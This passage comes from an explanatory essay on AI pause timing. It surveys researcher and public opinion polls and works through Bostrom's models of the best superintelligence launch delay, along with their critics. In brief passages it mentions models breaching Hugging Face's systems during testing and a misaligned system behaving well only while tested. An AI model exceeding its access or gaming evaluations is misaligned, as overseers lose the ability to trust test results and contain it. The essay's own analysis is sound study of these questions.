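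Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed the worry that a slower country or company would lose to a faster one, so the answers are a fairly good measure of what people want. But they are a poor guide to support for an actual pause, because that worry is often the main objection to one. Respondents also could not choose to stop altogether. "Current speed" meant the speed of 2023, so someone who was content with it then might want a slower pace now.

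Newer numbers come from much smaller samples. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what may be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With 103 people, chance alone could move a result by nearly ten percentage points either way, so the 40% is not clearly higher than the 35% from 2023. The questions also differed.

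Although these researchers want slower progress, nearly half of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, against 29% who expected a bad one. More than 60% also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. Many evidently expect good things from AI but also worry about where it is going.

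O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and used the answers of 4,260. They reported a response rate of 7.6%. They repeated several questions from 2023 polls of the British public to compare researchers' views with the public's.

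Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public didn't expect it to have one. The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year later, but the researchers in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

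O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to describe in their own words the one thing about AI that most worried them. About 1% said that progress might stall or pause, and 1.6% named its speed. If many researchers felt that people desperately need advanced AI soon, more might have mentioned a delay. This is weak evidence, however, because people asked what worries them about AI will naturally think of something AI might do, not of what would happen without it.

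About half of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". It isn't obvious why this forecast and this preference go together. Perhaps people see little point in holding back something that will come anyway, or perhaps enthusiasm makes AGI seem inevitable. Neither explanation would show that people need AGI.

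O'Donovan and colleagues summarise an earlier survey that did make people choose. Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 23% gave priority to pursuing AGI directly, while 77% preferred to design AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. But hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, so the question made pursuing AGI directly sound reckless. People who want AGI for its medical benefits, for example, might well have picked the second answer.

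### What does the public want?

Well before ChatGPT, Zhang (2019) found that Americans gave machines a 54% chance of reaching a high level of intelligence within ten years. They expected such machines to do more harm than good, yet expressed "mixed support" for developing them.

The fullest recent data come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute. The firm surveyed them by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the sample to match the population. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for any difference between people who answer such messages and people who ignore them.

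The respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. *Expert-level AI* matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and can pursue complex goals on its own. *Superhuman AI*, which is close to superintelligence, far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The respondents then rated possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against developing each kind.

Of the respondents, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But 66% also thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, which means that many must have accepted reasons on both sides.

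Most respondents (64%) said either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which was the view of 30%, or that developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. For expert-level AI, the combined figure was 56%. Only 16% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The equivalent figure for expert-level AI is unclear because Bryson Gillette gives it as 17% in one place and just under 10% in another.

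Most Americans accept some version of the medical argument but don't think anyone should hurry. Roughly a third would allow superhuman AI once it is safe, which is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. The 30% who never want it probably include most of the people who think, like Harari, that it is unnecessary, along with some who find it too dangerous. The survey can't separate these two groups, because agreeing that something is "a good reason to develop" AI is a much weaker claim than saying we need AI.

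Just under two thirds of the Americans surveyed supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures add up to more than 100% because people rated each approach separately, and some supported approaches that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. The results therefore don't show that two thirds of Americans would choose a pause over the alternatives.

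The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the poll, also had a position on the issue. It published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) three days before releasing its call for a prohibition. The descriptions that respondents read were fairly balanced, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". But respondents also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could turn into superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which probably made some of them more cautious.

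In other polls, support for a pause depended heavily on the choices people were given. In a YouGov poll listed by AI Impacts, 58% strongly supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 22% somewhat supported it, and 19% opposed it, which left almost nobody undecided. In other YouGov polls from 2023, between 58% and 61% supported a pause. In an American survey from the same year with more neutral wording, 51% supported a pause on AI research, 25% opposed it, and nearly a quarter were neutral or didn't know. Support ranged from 51% to 80%, but in every poll more people supported a pause than opposed it. Most of these people had probably never thought about who would enforce a pause or what would end it, and it isn't clear that they would still support one after hearing an argument about China.

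Petitions are an even worse guide. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the more than 33,700 people who signed the 2023 open letter as experts, but members of the public could sign it too. A count of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the letter and disagreed.

### Why do the surveys disagree?

The AI Impacts surveys are the best known and have drawn the most criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* in 2024 that many of the questions in the 2023 survey came from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. He pointed out that some required respondents to assume that developers will eventually build *high-level machine intelligence*, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which not every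 AI researcher believes will happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Dietterich is right that the survey told people to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. It then asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is the chance of disaster if someone builds such machines, so a researcher who thinks they are impossible could give the same answer without being worried.

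But this explains less than it seems to. Other respondents were asked whether "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, without being told to assume anything about high-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was also 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question all gave medians of 5% or 10%, and argues that this makes the finding robust.

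It is at least robust to those changes in wording. The more serious worry is about who answers. Grace and colleagues checked whether different groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, and most had. But they could only compare groups using facts that can be looked up, such as where somebody works, so the check can't show whether researchers who share Dietterich's view of the questions were less likely to respond.

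Only about 3% of respondents in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry, but this result and AI Impacts' could both be true. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still worry more about criminals using AI, which is already happening. Asking people for their single greatest worry leaves out anything they rank second, while asking everyone for the probability of extinction brings it to mind for people who had hardly considered it. Someone could therefore make researchers look either calm or frightened by choosing which survey to quote.

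Small differences in the wording or format of a question also change the forecasts, sometimes by decades. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would do so at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Some people were asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. For people who were instead asked for the probability by certain fixed years, the average was 34 years.

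Definitions can also shift over time. In Bensinger's chart, Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, gave a 99% chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 and a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. The second number was lower because Tang expected human scientists to improve so much by 2100 that machines would no longer be better than the best of them. Meanwhile, 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already exists, so it makes little sense to ask them how soon they want it.

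In two studies, experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but whether most experts were optimistic depended on whom the researchers surveyed. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the American public expected AI to have a favourable long-term impact. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the figures were 33% for people who work with AI and language technologies and 10% for the public.

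People at the frontier companies may differ most from the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and a sample of American adults whether AI will be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Of the staff, 91% expected it to, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These forecasts don't show whether Anthropic's staff want AI to advance that fast, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed the letter asking for the means to slow it down.

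### Forecasts, preferences and deadlines

Forecasts moved earlier again in the latest AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. The median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of the recipients responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

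Some individuals expect much earlier dates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He adds that AI might take another ten years to actually do even half of those jobs.

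A forecast matters to the urgency claim only when combined with a deadline. Suppose that AI would arrive in 2042 without a pause, and that people need it by 2070. Developers could pause for up to 28 years without missing that date, assuming that a pause delays AI by no more than its own length. If AI would arrive in 2030, they could pause for up to 40. So, other things equal, a person who expects AI very soon has less reason to oppose a pause on grounds of urgency, though people who predict early dates rarely point this out.

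The table lists dates for advanced AI from surveys and well-known participants in the debate. Only Bostrom's entry resembles a deadline, and he gives no year.

| Who | What they expect or want | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor | End of 2028 | Forecast |
| Sacher and colleagues | 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | By 2030 | Forecast |
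| Alexander | 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | By 2034 | Forecast |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Forecast |
| Amodei | AI could cure most major diseases | 2031 to 2036 | Forecast |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024 | 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task | By 2042 | Forecast |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | The same | By 2047 | Forecast |
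| Amodei | Slower improvement of frontier models, to allow more alignment research | Even an extra year or two would help | Preference |
| Open letter of 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Preference |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No date | Preference |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A global ban, perhaps followed one day by aligned superintelligence | No end date; decades or more | Preference |
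| Bostrom | Superintelligence in time to save people now alive from ageing and disease | Within their lifetimes | Deadline, without a year |

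## What delay would be best for people alive today?

Almost everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give these people the most life to look forward to. He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway. He postpones the *impersonal view*, which also counts people who might never exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

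On these terms he finds that even a large risk of catastrophe can be worth taking, though often only after some delay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence still face disease, old age and other dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. The patient may sensibly wait for a better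 surgeon, but not forever.

He points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. These deaths count against a delay, but even a small gain in safety could outweigh them. In a world of 8.2 billion people, 170,000 is about one in 48,000. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies during a delay, and that every life counts the same. Then a day's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about one in 48,000, and a year's delay if it lowers that chance by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Whether another year of safety research would do that is an empirical question that the death toll doesn't help answer.

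Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the catastrophe probability $x$ satisfies

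$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

The 97% figure assumes that the only alternative is never building superintelligence. A patient could accept that risk over never having surgery and still be foolish not to wait a few years for a better surgeon. The figure also depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

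### How long should the patient wait?

The second model makes the launch date a choice. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly mortality rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. The catastrophe probability would be $p_0$ if the launch happened today, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate $r$, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$. A person's expected remaining years are then

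$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom finds the date that makes the total as large as possible:

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

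If this is negative, the best delay is zero. The formula is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$.

Suppose research lowers the risk by 20% a year, so that $r = 0.223$. The rule is then to launch when the risk reaches about 9.8%. A starting risk of 50% takes about 7.3 years to fall to that level, and a starting risk of 20% takes about 3.2 years. If the risk starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

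When the risk of catastrophe is 9.8%, another year of research would cut it by about 2.2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had about a 90% chance of a successful launch, so waiting would lower the average person's chance of living to see one by nearly 2.3 points. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the small difference, so waiting and launching are equally good at this level of risk. If the risk is higher, people alive today would do better to wait, and if it is lower, they would do better to launch.

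Waiting can be very valuable even though the model counts only the lifespans of people alive today. With a starting risk of 50%, launching immediately gives them an average of 700 more years of life. Launching after 7.3 years gives them an average of about 1,059 more, although about 17% of them die before the launch.

The next table shows how the best delay depends on the pace of safety research when the risk starts at 50%.

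| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | People who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 4% |

The best delay is short if research lowers the risk very quickly, because the work is soon finished, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. At 1% a year, the first year of research would lower the risk from 50% to 49.5%, while 2.5% of people died. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. Slow progress justifies a long wait only if the starting risk is extremely high. At 99%, with the risk falling by 1% a year, the best delay is about 35 years.

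So the best delay depends heavily on $r$, which nobody knows. Researchers' estimates of today's catastrophe probability differ by more than a factor of ten, so they can hardly measure how fast it is falling. Bostrom offers his rates as illustrations rather than estimates.

The model also makes an early launch look better than it should, because it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A mortality rate of one in 40 a year means about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that his daily figure implies. He gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, but most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die later. If the rate is 1% a year, a rough figure for people now alive over the next decade, the rule becomes to launch once the risk from AI has fallen to 4%, and the best delay from a starting risk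 of 50% rises from 7.3 to 11.3 years.

Making life expectancy after launch longer than 1,400 years would have little effect on the threshold. If a successful launch made people immortal, the threshold in the example would rise only from 9.8% to 10.1%, because once life expectancy after launch is very long, the threshold depends mainly on people's chance of surviving until then. But if life expectancy after launch were only 60 years, the threshold would be 3.4%, and the best delay from 50% would be 12.1 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would largely stop people from ageing. If the therapies took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, the threshold would hardly change, because people would have to wait those ten years whatever the launch date was.

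### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several steps. The table applies the main steps to the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None; only years of life count | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 8.7% | 7.8 years |
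| Life after launch is twice as good | 14.3% | 5.6 years |
| People are moderately averse to risk | 11.6% | 6.5 years |

The discount represents *pure time preference*, which means caring less about something simply because it is further in the future. A year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a year today. With this discount, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18, so the break-even risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%. The effect on timing is small in the example but large when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

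Making life after launch better makes the best launch date earlier, but only up to a point. However good that life is, the threshold in the example could not rise above about 20%, because rushing would still waste an easy chance to make success more likely. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting. An impatient person who expects only a longer life has little reason to hurry, since most of the extra years are far away, but one who expects a much better life wants it to start soon.

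The last row deals with an attitude to gambling. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately, even though they would lose nothing on average. Bostrom represents this with the utility function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $x$ is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and $\gamma$ measures how quickly additional years lose value. He sets $\gamma$ at 0.26 on the basis of health economics studies. The launch moves later, but people would still accept a risk of nearly 12%.

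That value of $\gamma$ comes from people's choices about ordinary lifespans and medical risks. Nobody knows whether it still holds when people could gain more than a thousand years of life but everyone could die at once. A person might reasonably be far more cautious in that case.

### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can run it under tight control, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems. He therefore splits the time before launch into a first phase, which ends when AGI is technically ready, and a second phase, a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely.

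In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk is 50% today, it is about 30% when AGI is ready, 21% after the first four months and 15% a year later. Bostrom finds that the best pause in this case is 1.3 years, which ends exactly when the yearly rate drops from 25% to 10%. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause is 3.6 months. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

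He also considers what would happen if someone could bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, where the risk today is 50%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then hold it back for about four years. Superintelligence would arrive some two years sooner than with a five-year approach and a 1.3-year pause. The risk at launch would be about 20% instead of 15%, but the gains from working on the real system keep that increase fairly small.

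Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause depends on three things that the model takes for granted.

- Rushing to AGI doesn't raise the risk. In the model, $p_0$ is the same whether developers take five years or no time at all, although a hurried team might well build a more dangerous system.
- A finished AGI does no harm while researchers study it. The two OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during testing, before anyone had deployed them.
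- Someone is able to stop. Bostrom thinks decision-makers will have more control over the final pause than over the date when AGI becomes possible, but competition could take that control away.

If the first two assumptions are wrong, pausing earlier is better. If the third is wrong, moving quickly brings the world to a dangerous point and no pause follows.

The best delay also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. AI just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or set off a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall. But in one of his scenarios, where AGI is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if anti-ageing medicine had already cut mortality to one in 1,400. It would grow to nearly 15 years if people also discounted the future by 1.5% a year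 instead of 3%. Confidence that such medicine was coming would be enough to justify a longer pause. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with the same risk of dying as they face over less than ten years today.

This conclusion depends heavily on how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. Bostrom works out what would follow if it were possible but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Amodei estimates that biologists without powerful AI would need 50 to 100 years to make the advances he hopes it will bring within a decade. If he is right, only people who are young today would have much chance of benefiting.

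### What if developers can test the system?

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also models a developer who has to learn this from tests. In this model, the risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. A new test takes place each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. If the current risk is $r$ (here a probability, not a rate), the system fails the test with probability $r$ and otherwise passes.

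The developer's average estimate of the risk before the first test is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. These crude tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

When the system can be tested, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Testing can shorten the average delay as well as lengthen it. Bostrom compares two scenarios in which AGI is available today and only the medium-term pace of safety research differs. Testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years when that research is slow, but shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years when it is faster. In the second case, the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results make it worth launching sooner.

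However, this model assumes that a system does not behave differently because it is being tested. A misaligned system that recognised a test might behave well until it was over, and a series of passes would then give the developer unwarranted confidence. Bostrom also points out that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### The old, the sick and the poor

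The best delay differs greatly from person to person, which an average over the whole population hides. Under the basic rule, if the catastrophe risk falls by 20% a year, someone with a 5% yearly risk of death, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should want the launch once the catastrophe risk falls to about 18%. A healthy 20-year-old in the same country already has the low mortality that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring, and loses almost no chance of survival by waiting several years.

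The sick and the very poor, like the old, have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. *Prioritarians*, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore usually want it sooner than would be best on average. Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries can wait longer because they are younger on average. He finds that this age difference only partly offsets the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He doesn't calculate how much earlier a prioritarian should want to launch.

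It is less clear whether someone with few years left is worse off than someone who has lived only a few years. Bostrom doubts that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible to him that the 10-year-old deserves the dose more just for having lived less.

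Bostrom responds at more length to the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. On that view, the old would gain little from a launch, while the young could lose the rest of a normal lifespan, so a much longer delay would be best. He replies that extra years look unattractive in old age mostly because of pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

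His reply is convincing, but it assumes that the old and the poor would get the therapies. If only rich people could afford them, the poor would share the risk of extinction without getting the main benefit, and the prioritarian argument would support delay.

### Should people who don't exist yet count?

If everyone died, the living would lose their remaining years and nobody would ever be born again. Bostrom counts only the first loss in his models. He posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, where one commenter compared its moral view to that of someone who would kill other people to stay alive. The commenter added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

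Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He said it may be one part of a more complicated morality, in which case it is useful to work out what that part implies by itself. He had earlier done the same for the impersonal view, in papers such as "Astronomical Waste". He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. He said they spend far more on amenities for the living than on climate change or nuclear waste, and leave large debts to later generations.

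The commenter agreed that governments care less about future people, but objected that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The objection is a good one, because even modest concern for the future changes the result a great deal. Another reader adjusted the basic model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the example where risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, this would justify a delay of about 15 years instead of 7, and the risk at launch would be 1.7% instead of 9.8%.

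Some commenters defended the person-affecting approach. One doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, the way people save and spend, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The commenter thought people's concern for humanity's future is real but may well be weaker than their wish to avoid Alzheimer's disease or keep their parents alive. Another commenter denied that the view is selfish, arguing that some very altruistic people hold it because they think morality is about helping those who exist, and that it isn't obvious that creating new happy people helps anyone.

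The second defence is right that someone who cares equally about eight billion strangers is not selfish. The first is weaker, because a couple who choose to have one child, or none, may still want humanity to carry on, just as someone who never visits a museum may not want it to burn down. How people spend their money also reveals little about whether they would accept a one in ten chance of everyone dying.

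### What do people who are alive now want?

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a different complaint, that Bostrom's formulas contain only the length and quality of each person's own life. People alive today also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could take account of these wishes, since the people who have them exist.

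Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that caring about one's children and grandchildren favours a later launch, while caring about one's parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and he expected the two to roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. He answered the wish to understand the world by saying that most technology is already a mystery to most people, and that AI could explain it better.

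The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this cancelling out works only among people already alive. He also cares about future generations, and nobody's love for their grandparents offsets that. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked whether they would accept a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd. He may be overstating this, since most Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey saw ending disease, ageing and death as a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But even more saw possible extinction as a good reason not to, and the survey didn't measure how they would weigh one against the other.

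Häggström is most troubled that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take what he calls the most momentous action in human history.

Kulveit raised a related worry that the surgery analogy lets a planner decide when to operate, whatever the patient wants. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. Similarly, people can study the consequences of different launch dates without settling who ought to choose between them. He added that the process that decides the launch date probably won't be the most legitimate one, so the important question may be how different people can influence that process.

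This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it exposes a limit of the analogy. A patient who fears the surgeon can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. A 20-year-old who would rather wait would have to undergo the same operation as an 80-year-old who badly wants it.

### Would it be acceptable if only a few survived?

In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. One reader thought this undermined the argument. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people can expect without a launch, so the launch would be an improvement by the first model's measure, even though almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

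Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also gave two reasons for judging the cases differently. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. And the outcome is extremely unequal when a few people gain enormously while most die, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the original gamble.

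The reader responded that the original gamble is in one way worse than the massacre. The 3% who survive the massacre can have children and rebuild, which is impossible if everyone dies. So anyone who rejects the massacre and cares even slightly about the future has a reason to reject the gamble too.

Bostrom's two reasons do distinguish the cases, but neither is part of his models. Someone who needs them to reject the massacre has already accepted that maximising average lifespan isn't a sufficient guide. They can then consistently say that a 10% risk of killing everybody is too high, even where launching would maximise average lifespan.

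### How will people use the paper?

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to argue for going faster and, when challenged, retreat to saying it is only a calculation under narrow assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He said the same is true of much of his other work, and that his work would lose what little value it might have if he tried much harder to stay on message.

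Häggström is more critical, calling the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis now while postponing the one that includes future generations. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He also feared that it would encourage Amodei to race ahead, although Amodei has since called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

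Some of the paper's wording makes it easier to misuse. Bostrom calls surgery *the* appropriate analogy without saying that this holds for somebody who ignores future generations. The copy on his website also states that "it becomes clear" that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The LessWrong version says "plausible" instead of "clear", which is closer to what the models can support.

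But critics can be selective too. Häggström notes that in some cases an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. This holds only in the basic model, and only if the risk will never fall. If it falls by even a tenth of a percent a year, the best delay is nearly 17 years. If it stays at 95% forever and people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch.

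## How does the best delay change when growth and future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out everyone not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted mainly those people. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and, by his figure, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the region could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it therefore means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, he puts the loss at about $10^{29}$ potential lives per second.

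Bostrom concludes that someone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it. Raising the chance that this future happens at all by one percentage point would gain about as much in expectation. He therefore thinks that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, later writers often use his phrase for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

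This result depends on caring about distant lives nearly as much as present ones. Someone who discounted the future by 1% a year would accept a delay of only about one year for the same percentage point. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that giving distant lives nearly equal weight would justify reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

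The 10-million-year figure also includes only the loss from being late. It leaves out the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay.

### Waiting among other dangers

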